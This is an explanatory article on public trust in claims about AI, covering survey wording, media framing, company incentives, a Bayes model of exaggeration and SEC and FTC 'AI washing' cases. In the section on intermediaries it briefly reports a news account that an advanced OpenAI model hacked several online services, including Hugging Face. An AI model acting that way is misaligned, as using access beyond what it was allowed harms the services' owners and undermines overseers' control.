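# Public trust in claims about AI: the roles of companies, news media, outrage and politics

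## What it means to trust a claim about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the general name for computer systems that do work people once thought only humans could do, such as writing an essay, reading a medical scan or driving a car. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, companies, journalists, scientists and politicians have made many claims about these systems. They have said that a new model makes fewer mistakes than the last one, that AI will wipe out a certain share of office jobs, and that it could cure cancer or slip out of human control. Most people who hear such claims have no way to check them, but they act on some of them when they choose a degree, let a child do homework with a chatbot, or vote.

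To trust a claim is to be ready to act on it without having checked it. A researcher who reruns a company's test and gets the same score doesn't need to trust the company's claim, but someone who buys the product after reading about the score does. Psychologists define trust between people similarly, as a willingness to be vulnerable to what somebody else does. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between judging that something deserves trust, trusting it, and relying on it. The three often don't match. In one cross-cultural study that the paper describes, people reported trusting moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, but both shifted their judgements by similar amounts. So when someone tells a pollster that she doesn't trust AI, her answer is only weak evidence of what she will do.

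### The claim, the product, the company and the overseers

Suppose a company announces that its chatbot now gives safe medical advice. Trusting the claim means being ready to act as if the advice is safe. Trusting the product means typing in one's symptoms and following the answer, which a person can do without having heard the announcement. Trusting the company means expecting its managers to tell the truth and to put things right if the advice hurts someone. Trusting the overseers (regulators, legislators and courts) means expecting that one of them would have stopped an unsafe release.

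Pollsters usually ask about one or two of these. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) asked how much people trust the information that AI provides, which is a question about the product. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked whether people had confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly and, separately, in the government to regulate it. A person could answer all of these questions without revealing whether she believes that a particular model makes half as many errors as the one before.

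Commentators often combine different kinds of trust into a single "trust in AI". Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that the public's trust in AI-generated information was largely unchanged from a year earlier, but the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen from 44% to 55%. The technology news site The Decoder headlined its story *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Researchers also mix different kinds of trust. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, first coded whether each post expressed trust or distrust in generative AI "models or companies", so praise for ChatGPT's computer code and an attack on OpenAI's management would both count as opinions about one thing. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed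 251 studies and found that the word "trust" appeared more than a hundred times in the average paper, although only about a tenth of the papers focused on trust. The word's meaning ranged from technical reliability to faith in developers and institutions.

The four influence one another. When Li, Zheng and Xu (2025) surveyed 981 US adults for *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"*, people who had more trust in AI corporations and in science had better opinions of AI, and trust predicted those opinions more strongly than media use or knowledge did. But trust in one doesn't automatically carry over to another. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026), a comparison of Denmark and Romania, reports that Danes have high trust in their public institutions and solid trust in their news media, but more moderate and conditional trust in AI. In *Conditional Values*, an analysis of survey data from 24 countries,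 Flanders and Nungsari (2026) conclude that trust in an AI system's competence, in technology companies, in regulators, in scientific experts and in news organisations are "not interchangeable". They describe two opposite routes to a favourable view of AI. Some people may welcome it because they expect sound institutions to steer it, and others because they think the institutions are corrupt and hope a machine will be fairer. The survey data can't show which route people take.

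Somebody can use AI every day and still distrust the people who make it. A translator may let a chatbot write her first drafts because she can spot its errors in seconds, and still expect the company to mishandle her clients' documents. In the Pew survey, 49% of US adults used chatbots and 59% had little or no confidence in the companies. Those shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% of adults belong to both groups, and the real figure is probably much higher. In a survey for Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, though worry about a technology is different from distrust of its makers.

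People who use AI more tend to trust it more. NORC found that 80% of people who use AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in its information, against 20% of people who never use it. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), daily users preferred an AI chief executive's judgement on AI regulation to that of their member of Congress, by 44% to 34%. NORC's analysts suggest that familiarity builds confidence, but a single survey can't distinguish this from the possibility that people who already trusted AI were more likely to start using it.

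### Why people rely on intermediaries

Distrust of a company would matter less if users could check its claims for themselves. This is hard partly because companies replace their systems within months. A person might find in spring that a chatbot can't add up a column of figures, but that chatbot may have been replaced by autumn.

The tests are also technical. A company usually backs a claim about a model's ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The meaning of the score depends on details that newspapers rarely report, such as how many attempts the model got at each task and whether its training data already contained the answers. Trying the model for an afternoon is no substitute, because a handful of successes or failures is weak evidence of its error rate.

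Much of the evidence also stays inside the company, which holds the training data, the internal test results and the logs of what went wrong. In 2026 TechSpot reported that one of OpenAI's most advanced models had hacked several online services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Readers had to decide whether to believe the report without being able to check the logs.

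Regular use does little to close this gap. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked which of twelve statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right, about what they would have scored by guessing and one percentage point more than the public as a whole.

People therefore rely on journalists, scientists, regulators, employers, friends and politicians, and they have to judge these intermediaries too. According to Computing's *The age of mistrust, and why it's AI's biggest problem*, 84% of the British public fear that the government will put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when it regulates AI. A regulator seen this way can't lend much credibility to a company's claim, even a true one. AI products have also become intermediaries. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten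 US adults read the AI summaries above search results. A person who looks up a company's claim about its AI may therefore get the answer from that same company's AI.

### Calibration

Trust in claims about AI can be too high or too low. The goal is calibration, which means believing claims as strongly as the share of such claims that prove true warrants. Suppose a person thinks each claim in a group is 80% likely to be true. She is well calibrated if about eight in ten prove true. If only five in ten do, she believes too readily, and if all ten do, she is too doubtful. But a well-calibrated person can still be poorly informed. Someone who knows that half of all product announcements come true, and so gives each one even odds, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which announcements are more likely to come true.

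People can make the mistake of trusting a false claim about AI or distrusting a true one. A lawyer might believe a vendor's false assurance that its chatbot never makes up court cases, and file a brief citing invented cases without looking them up. A patient might hear a true claim that a piece of software finds tumours that doctors miss, take it for sales talk, and turn down the extra reading of her scan.

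Researchers who study trust in AI systems, as opposed to claims about them, call the corresponding errors overtrust and undertrust. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), people who overtrust a system expose themselves to preventable harm, while those who undertrust it lose the benefit of something that works. Everett and colleagues point out that engineers may be able to make a system reliable but can't program people's trust in it, because people infer trustworthiness from limited cues that may have little to do with how the system performs.

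Measuring calibration is hard because someone has to establish the truth first. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. According to Axios, research suggests the actual share of job losses is smaller, but the two figures are not directly comparable. One dismissed worker may have dozens of acquaintances who could all truthfully answer yes, so the 27% could be right even if far fewer than 27% of workers had lost a job to AI. Respondents could also be mistaken, since workers seldom know for certain why their employer let them go.

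### Hype, agenda-setting, framing and outrage

Hype is any statement that claims more than the evidence supports, whoever makes it. Sales talk is the familiar kind, but a warning can be hype too. *Why People Don't Trust AI and What to Do About It*, a letter from inside the AI industry, argues that leading companies have exaggerated AI's dangers to make their products seem extraordinarily powerful, for instance by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. But a warning that serves the speaker's interests may still be true, and it is hype only if it goes beyond the evidence.

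Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which subjects people think are important. Editors who run a story about AI and jobs every day for a month may persuade no one that AI destroys jobs, but they may still convince readers that jobs are the main question about AI and that others, such as its use by the police, are minor.

A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by which aspects of a subject a text stresses. For example, two accurate reports on a new data centre, a building full of the computers that run AI, might differ because one stresses the jobs it will bring and the other the electricity it will use. When Quinnipiac University pollsters offered a short list of reasons, opponents of a local data centre most often picked electricity costs and supporters most often picked job creation. This doesn't prove a framing effect, because people may choose a reason that suits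 a view they already hold. To tell the two apart, researchers have to run experiments in which different people read different texts.

Outrage is anger at a perceived moral wrong, together with a wish to see someone blamed or punished. Unlike worry, it involves a culprit. An illustrator may worry that she will lose commissions to AI, but she feels outrage when she learns that a company trained its model on her drawings without asking. The Rutgers researchers counted the two feelings separately and found that half of Americans were worried and 30% were angry. People can be outraged over true claims as well as false ones, so the strength of their outrage doesn't show whether a claim is true.

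### From a company's statement to the treatment of AI

Claims about AI tend to pass from companies to editors, readers and politicians. Suppose a company says its new model can do a junior accountant's work. Editors decide whether to run the story and whether to lead with, say, cheaper tax returns or trainees who can't find work. Readers respond with interest, fear or anger, or ignore the story. A candidate for office notices the anger and promises a tax on companies that replace workers. People then treat AI, its users and its makers differently. Clients demand a discount when they learn that their accountant used AI, the accountant stops mentioning it, and a town council rejects the company's data centre.

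News editors can improve or worsen the public's calibration through the claims they choose to print. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of company claims are true. If editors print 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, 82% of the claims readers see are true. If editors prefer surprising claims, and so print half of the true ones and 80% of the false ones, the share falls to 48%, even though the companies are just as honest as before.

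Small omissions matter as well. In August 2026, the Euronews article *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Lahiri, 2026) reported a poll by the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab in which a majority of 1,088 respondents distrusted every one of nine AI leaders. The article left out that the respondents were all between 18 and 34, which TechSpot included, so a correct figure about young adults reached Euronews readers as a figure about the public.

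Influence also runs backwards along the chain. Editors watch which stories readers open. Politicians respond to public opinion, but they also change it. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026 the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The most likely explanation is that the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that time. A company that gets a bad poll may also change its message. In the industry letter about hype, the writer urges people in AI to do this by dropping the talk of doom in order to win back trust. *Policy, not PR, will determine Gen Z's trust in AI*, a Brookings commentary, takes the opposite view of the remedy. If it is right, companies that change only their message will gain little trust among young people.

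## What surveys show about public trust in AI

Surveys are the best evidence of how the public feels about AI, but most don't measure trust in claims about it. Pollsters usually ask whether AI is good or bad, whether it excites or worries people, or whether people trust some institution to handle it. The answers depend a good deal on how pollsters word their questions and recruit respondents.

### Random samples and volunteers

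*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026), an article on the statistics site Our World in Data, compares five American surveys from 2026. Roser included only surveys with probability samples, in which people are picked at random. Quinnipiac University dialled random telephone numbers. The other four pollsters used panels recruited at random, mostly by writing to randomly chosen addresses. All five weighted their results, counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matched the adult population in characteristics such as age and education.

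Roser left out opt-in polls, which draw on online panels that anyone can join, often for a small payment. Pollsters weight these polls too, but weighting only corrects for the traits that pollsters measure. Someone who joins an online panel probably spends more time online, and is more likely to have tried a chatbot, than someone of the same age and education who doesn't join. Frequent users of AI tend to think better of it, so opt-in polls may overstate how favorably the public views AI, though nobody can work out by how much. Some panel members also click through without reading the questions. As an example, Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked its random panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

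A larger sample doesn't solve this, because it reduces only the error that comes from chance. Opt-in polls are still useful for some purposes, such as comparing two versions of a question by showing each to half of the sample.

### Five ways of asking

Roser's five surveys came from Pew Research Center (2026), Gallup with Bentley University (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026), Quinnipiac University, the University of Pennsylvania (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the polling firm Ipsos (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). None of the five questions mentions trust.

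| Pollster | Adults and dates (2026) | Question, in short | Negative | In between | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488, June 22–28 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley | 3,270, May 4–11 | Does AI do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each? | 39% | 52% | 9% |
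| Quinnipiac University | 1,397, March 19–23 | In your day-to-day life, will AI do more good than harm, or more harm than good? | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320, June 16–July 19 | Over the next 10 years, will AI's impact on the US be positive, negative or equal? | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Ipsos for ABC News | 2,545, October 9–13 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% | Not offered | 42% |

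Negative answers were more common than positive ones in every survey, but the size of the gap depended on the wording. Pew's respondents were more than five times as likely to be mainly concerned as mainly excited. In the Ipsos poll, which made people choose a side, the ratio of negative to positive answers was less than 1.5 to 1.

The results differ mainly because some surveys offer a middle answer. Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked about harm and good, but only Gallup let people say "equal amounts". Quinnipiac's negative share was 16 points higher and its positive share 25 points higher, so it looks as if many people who choose the middle would choose the positive answer if they had to pick a side. The comparison is rough, because Quinnipiac asked about daily life and interviewed by telephone, while Gallup asked about AI in general on the web. Still, the 9% who chose the positive answer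 in the Pew and Gallup surveys are a poor estimate of how many Americans see any good in AI. When Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately, 35% were at least somewhat excited and 80% at least somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both.

People also judge AI's effect on society more harshly than its effect on themselves. In the Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society, while 49% called it bad for them personally and 50% called it good. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which half of voters thought AI was good in day-to-day life and 37% thought it was good for society. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) web survey of 2,519 adults, 49% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society and 35% saw it as that risky for the average American. The gap is wider on jobs. Quinnipiac found that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities,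 while 30% of workers were concerned about their own job. One plausible reason is that people know their own lives firsthand but learn about society largely from the news.

Naming a product may also make answers more favorable. When Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters in December 2025 whether AI programs "like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, 41% said good and 40% said bad. Five months earlier, "good" had led by 20 points on the same question.

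### Changes since 2021

Pew has asked its question every year since 2021, when 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited. The figure was 38% in December 2022 and 52% in summer 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The 2021 question was worded differently, with a short definition of AI at the start and a reference to "artificial intelligence computer programs". That difference can't explain the jump, because the 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same wording. ChatGPT's release fits the timing much better.

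The national share of adults who are mainly concerned about AI has stayed flat since 2023, but two age groups have moved in opposite directions. According to McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, the share of adults under 30 who were mainly concerned rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while the share among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 47%.

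In Gallup's polls, by contrast, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. That was about the same as in 2023, but news reports that summer, such as Semafor's, led with the rise from the year before, and a reader could easily have taken it for a record. The share was a record only among adults aged 18 to 29, at 47%, up from 30% in 2023.

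Polls differ on how much attitudes toward AI worsened over the past year. Negative answers rose by 11 points in Quinnipiac's poll and 8 in Gallup's, but by only 2 in Pew's, which is within the margin of error. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in late winter and again in summer 2026, and found no significant change in how many expected AI to harm the country. Individuals often changed their answers, however. The correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Many people seem to have no firm opinion about AI in general, so a change of a few points in one poll is weak evidence of a shift in public opinion.

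Worry about jobs has risen more consistently. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup asked about the next 10 years and found 79%, up from 73% in 2025.

### Trust in companies and in government

Gallup asks how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In 2023, 21% trusted them "a lot" or "some". Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) put the share at 31%, and it fell to 27% in 2026. The question covers every business that uses AI, so respondents may have been thinking of a bank or supermarket rather than OpenAI.

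In June, Anthropic (2026), the AI company that makes the chatbot Claude, published results from a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. The polling firm YouGov interviewed them in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. Independent experts got 43%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and state and local government 19%.

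Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.6 points, which covers only chance. YouGov drew the sample from its own online panel with quotas, so the true error could be much larger. Anthropic also chose the questions and presented the results next to its own proposals for regulation. But a company that wanted flattering numbers would be unlikely to have published that 15%. The low ranking of AI companies is probably right, but the exact figure deserves less weight than one from a random sample.

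Americans' trust in their government on AI is also low, though how low again depends on the question. In spring 2025, Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while Pew found that 44% trusted it to regulate AI effectively and 47% didn't. Some of this distrust has little to do with AI. In Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026*, 74% of Americans didn't trust the federal government to act in society's interest on anything.

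Yet in Quinnipiac's poll 74% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and 76% said businesses weren't open enough about how they use it. People can distrust the government and still prefer its rules to leaving the companies alone. Only 5% thought the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, while 47% thought they didn't and 46% said they didn't know enough to say.

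### What people want done

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 randomly selected American adults by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities of both parties said it was too fast, though Democrats were more likely to say so. Eight in ten adults thought the government should make it a priority to protect workers and keep AI under human control.

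CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. One reason may be the benefits they hope for. In Anthropic's survey, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. Of the 13 areas of life in the Annenberg survey, medical research was the only one where more people expected AI to do good than harm, by 57% to 16%. Personal privacy came last, with 6% expecting good and 69% expecting harm.

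Support for slowing down also shrinks when people have to choose between measures. When Anthropic asked respondents to pick the three steps that would best make AI benefit humanity, 47% chose legal liability for companies that cause harm, 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth and 27% chose slowing development. The gap with AP-NORC may come partly from the ten months between the surveys and partly from the difference between saying that AI development is too fast and wanting someone to slow it down.

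Questions about human extinction need similar care. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. People can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely, so this result may not support Roser's conclusion that most Americans believe there is such a risk. When Ipsos asked people in October to rate the risk itself, 33% called it high.

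### Differences between countries

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* draws on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. On average, 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said such products made them nervous. An average of 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI. That share was highest in Singapore (81%) and Indonesia (76%), and lowest in the United States.

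Edelman (2025), a public relations firm that runs a yearly survey on trust, asked people in five countries whether they embraced or rejected the growing use of AI. In China, 54% embraced it and 10% rejected it, while in Brazil 35% embraced it and 24% rejected it. In Britain, Germany and the United States, between 16% and 18% embraced it and over 40% rejected it. According to Axios' *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S* (2023), an earlier Edelman survey found that 72% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans.

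Question wording affects international surveys as much as it does US ones. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covered 25 countries, found more people concerned than excited, and no country where more than three in ten were mainly excited. Ipsos asks people to agree or disagree with a statement, and many people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. Pew asks whether they are more concerned or more excited, and offers a middle answer. A country can therefore look keen on AI in an Ipsos survey and wary in a Pew one.

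Researchers have suggested several reasons for the differences, including money. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, the most excited countries, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where most people expected AI to help the economy. The causation could run either way, since people who already like AI may also predict that it will bring growth. But surveys also find differences by income within countries. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that in Edelman's survey 54% of low-income workers expected AI to leave them behind, compared with 31% of high-income workers. In the US and Britain, more than 65% of low-income workers expected this. Quinnipiac found that 26% of Americans with household incomes under $50,000 thought AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared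 with 52% of those with incomes above $200,000.

Another explanation is that people who trust their institutions extend this trust to AI. On Edelman's (2026) index, which averages people's trust in business, government, the media and charities, China scores 80, the United States 47 and Japan under 40. Trust in the government to regulate AI is also low in the US and Japan. The two measures match less well elsewhere. Colombia scores only 49 on the index, yet 66% of Colombians in the Ipsos survey trusted their government to regulate AI. The Netherlands scores in the high fifties, but only 48% of the Dutch did. General trust probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation.

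A third possibility is that people in richer countries have heard more about AI, including the bad news. Pew found that about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the US had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. But Singapore doesn't fit this explanation well, since it is one of the world's richest countries and its people are among the most trusting. Some figures on AI use at work don't fit well either. In a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, over 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates used AI regularly, and their trust in it was also high. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it, and 40% to 48% trusted it. The survey was online, so respondents in Nigeria were mostly educated people in cities, but the differences between countries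 remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education.

### Use, knowledge and trust

In the US, more people use AI than a year ago, but fewer like it. Quinnipiac found that the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who thought they could trust its information at least most of the time stayed at about a fifth. Within any one survey, though, frequent users are the most favourable. In the Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive impact on the country and 29% expected a negative one. Among light users, 14% expected a positive impact and 40% a negative one, and among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, the figures were 9% and 54%.

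These facts can all be true if opinion of AI falls in every group while the groups change size. Suppose 20% of people use AI daily, and 50% of them like it, compared with 20% of everyone else. Then 26% of the public likes AI. A year later, 40% of people use it daily, but only 35% of daily users and 12% of everyone else like it. Daily users are still much more likely than others to like AI, but the share of the public that likes it has dropped to 21%.

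People who start using AI late are probably less enthusiastic about it than those who started early. In Anthropic's survey, nearly two-thirds of those who used AI every day both at work and at home described themselves as early adopters of technology, against 30% of the public, and the company thinks this outlook explains much of why these users worry less. People may also judge AI by something other than how well it works for them. A student, for example, can find a chatbot excellent for essays and conclude that nobody will pay her to write. Young adults are the clearest case. In Quinnipiac's poll, 64% of Generation Z (born between 1997 and 2008) said they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI, and 81% expected it to reduce job opportunities, a larger share than in any older generation.

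In the Annenberg survey, the share of respondents using AI almost every day fell from 22% in late winter to 16% in summer 2026. The drop was largest among people under 30, so students being on holiday may explain part of it.

Americans have become more sceptical about AI since 2024, even though the share who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about it has risen from 64% to 70%. Companies often assume that people would trust AI more if they knew more about it. When Gallup and Bentley first asked whether people trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, Bentley-Gallup (2023) suggested that a "knowledge deficit" might explain why so few did. The 2024 results gave this some support. According to HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, they showed that Americans who knew more tended to be less sceptical, although the researchers still thought openness would do businesses more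 good than education.

Quinnipiac's figures suggest why knowledge of AI has no simple relationship with trust in it. Of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 25% trusted its information at least most of the time, compared with 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But the first group was also more likely to be very concerned about AI (50% against 31%) and to think its developers didn't represent their interests (64% against 29%). People who say they know more seem to trust AI's information more and its developers less. These groups are based on people's own ratings of their knowledge, which the Rutgers quiz showed to be unreliable.

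AI experts are more hopeful than the public about most things. In 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. According to the Stanford report, 73% of them expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. Experts may be more hopeful because of what they have learned from working in AI, but people who expect good things from AI are also more likely to go into the field, and experts earn their living from it. Few people in either group expected AI to be good for elections (11% of experts and 9% of the public).

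The public's worry doesn't come from overestimating AI's abilities either. Americans in Gallup's 2026 survey still thought AI did worse than people at every task listed, from driving to giving medical advice. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and the public, found that when the two groups disagreed about AI's future abilities, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. If the experts are right, better-informed people would expect more from AI, which might well make them more worried about their jobs.

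## What AI companies say, and why people discount it

Few Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about AI, yet much of what people hear about the technology starts with those companies. The companies know things about their systems that outsiders don't, and they gain when people believe them. What they gain depends on the kind of statement and the audience.

### Launches, scores, forecasts and warnings

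Companies stage product launches and demonstrations mainly to win customers, but investors also watch them for signs that research is turning into revenue. Companies are tempted to show a product at its best or advertise it before it is ready, and the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own watchdog, has objected to both. According to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026), the division has also criticised productivity claims based on users' impressions instead of measurements. Its decisions aren't legally binding, but regulators and lawyers can cite them.

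Benchmark scores matter most to software developers and business customers choosing between models, and to researchers deciding where to work. AI companies choose which of their results to publish. If a company's model comes first on eight out of twenty tests, the company can announce only those eight without saying anything false.

Forecasts about jobs interest investors most. If AI will soon do half of all office work, much of the money that employers now spend on salaries could go to AI companies, so a forecast of mass unemployment is also an estimate of those companies' future revenue. Employers may conclude that they need to hurry to automate before their competitors do. Office workers hear the same forecast but have little to gain from it.

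AI companies direct their warnings of danger largely at regulators and legislators. A company that warns early may get a say in the rules, and researchers who worry about AI may prefer an employer who shares their concern. Warnings can also give the speaker a reputation for candour. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a small group of AI leaders, himself included, shouldn't be in charge of the technology's future. Chief executives often put their forecasts and warnings into long essays for general readers. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares two of these essays, by the heads of the two leading developers, and finds that they differ in style but share a rhetorical structure, even though competitors have good reason to sound different.

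*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), which deals with how organisations write about AI in public consultations, points out that regulators, competitors, customers and investors all read the same submission. An organisation's public position may therefore differ from the one it would give in a survey. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the bind this creates. Many people who hear companies say that today's AI will transform their lives see little sign of it, and people who hear that future AI could be catastrophically powerful ask why companies are racing to build it. But the leading companies use new models weeks before the public does and see early training data months ahead, so they may be warning about progress that nobody outside can see.

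### How exaggeration discredits true claims

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much an announcement should change a reader's mind. Imagine a firm in which one research project in ten leads to a breakthrough. The firm announces every real breakthrough, and it also announces as breakthroughs a share *h* of the projects that led to nothing much. A reader who sees an announcement should then think it real with probability

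0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × *h*)

If *h* is 0.5, this comes to about 18%. Out of 100 projects, the firm announces 10 real breakthroughs and 45 false ones, so 10 of its 55 announcements are true. If *h* is 0.05, it announces the same 10 real ones but only 4 or 5 false ones, and the probability is about 69%. If the firm announced everything, the reader's estimate would stay at 10%.

The boastful firm exaggerates half the time, and the reader can't tell its 10 real breakthroughs from its 45 false ones, so she gives each one an 18% chance of being real. If one of the real ones is a cure for a disease, she will probably dismiss it, and her reasoning will be correct.

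Exaggeration doesn't even help a firm if readers know how often it exaggerates. The boastful firm makes 55 announcements and readers give each an 18% chance of being true, which adds up to 10 believed breakthroughs. A careful firm, with *h* at 0.05, makes 14.5 announcements on average and readers give each a 69% chance, which also adds up to 10. But if readers can't tell the two firms apart, as may happen when people think of "AI companies" as a single group, they give every announcement a 29% chance, because only 20 of the combined 69.5 are real. The boastful firm's exaggerations have then lowered the careful firm's credibility from 69% to 29%, while its own has risen from 18% to 29%.

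Readers also judge announcements differently because they disagree about how common breakthroughs are. Someone who thinks that 2% of AI projects lead to breakthroughs should give the boastful firm's announcement about a 4% chance of being true, and someone who thinks that 40% do should give it 57%, even if both judge the firm's honesty in the same way.

The example treats claims as simply true or false, but most exaggerations are matters of degree. Still, it suggests that any penalty for making a false announcement would help.

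### AI washing

Two American agencies punish *AI washing*, which means overstating how much AI a product or firm uses, or what that AI can do. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers and has recently also pursued false claims made to businesses.

In March 2024, the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. Delphia had said it analysed clients' data with AI to shape its investment advice. According to the law firm O'Melveny's *SEC Targets "AI Washing" in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers*, Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had no such algorithm, corrected some of its documents, and then made false claims again. Global Predictions, according to Intelligize's *SEC Dings Investment Advisors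 for AI Washing; Are Public Companies Next?*, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, as WilmerHale's *SEC Brings Two More "AI Washing" Enforcement Actions Against Investment Advisers* (2024) reports. Fortune (2024) quoted Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, as saying that executives might think talking about AI would raise their share price. Later that year the SEC settled with the investment firm Rimar, whose chief executive agreed to pay over $460,000 and leave the securities industry for five years, according to Seward & Kissel (2024). A Rimar board member agreed to pay $60,000.

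One example is Nate, a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, said that AI completed its users' purchases. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) alleges that he raised over $42 million on such false statements. He claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, while the government puts the true automation rate at "effectively zero". The Justice Department, which has charged him criminally, alleges that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand, and that he told employees the automation rate was a trade secret. An official quoted by Fortune (2025) said that this kind of deception "makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs", which matches the result of the Bayes example.

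The FTC opened Operation AI Comply in September 2024 with five cases, three of which concerned schemes that promised people an income from online shops run with AI. One of these, Ascend, had cost its customers at least $25 million, according to the complaint. The table shows four FTC cases that were about what a product could do. The FTC (2025) sued Air AI in August 2025 and settled in March 2026. The Cox Media Group settlement followed in May. The law firm Benesch describes the Workado case.

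| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC found or alleged | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could stand in for a human one | The company never tested whether its chatbot matched a human lawyer | $193,000 |
| Workado | Its software for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate | The software was right 53% of the time | None |
| Air AI | Its "conversational AI" could replace customer service staff and make buyers large sums | The company misrepresented its services, buyers' likely earnings and its refunds | $50,000 of an $18 million judgment |
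| Cox Media Group and two partners | Their AI targeted advertisements by listening to conversations near smart devices | The firms listened to nothing and resold email lists | $930,000 |

These sums are small compared with what exaggeration can bring in. Air AI's operators will pay less than 0.3% of the judgment, because they can't afford the rest, and Workado paid nothing. Criminal charges like those against Saniger are probably a stronger deterrent, but they are rare.

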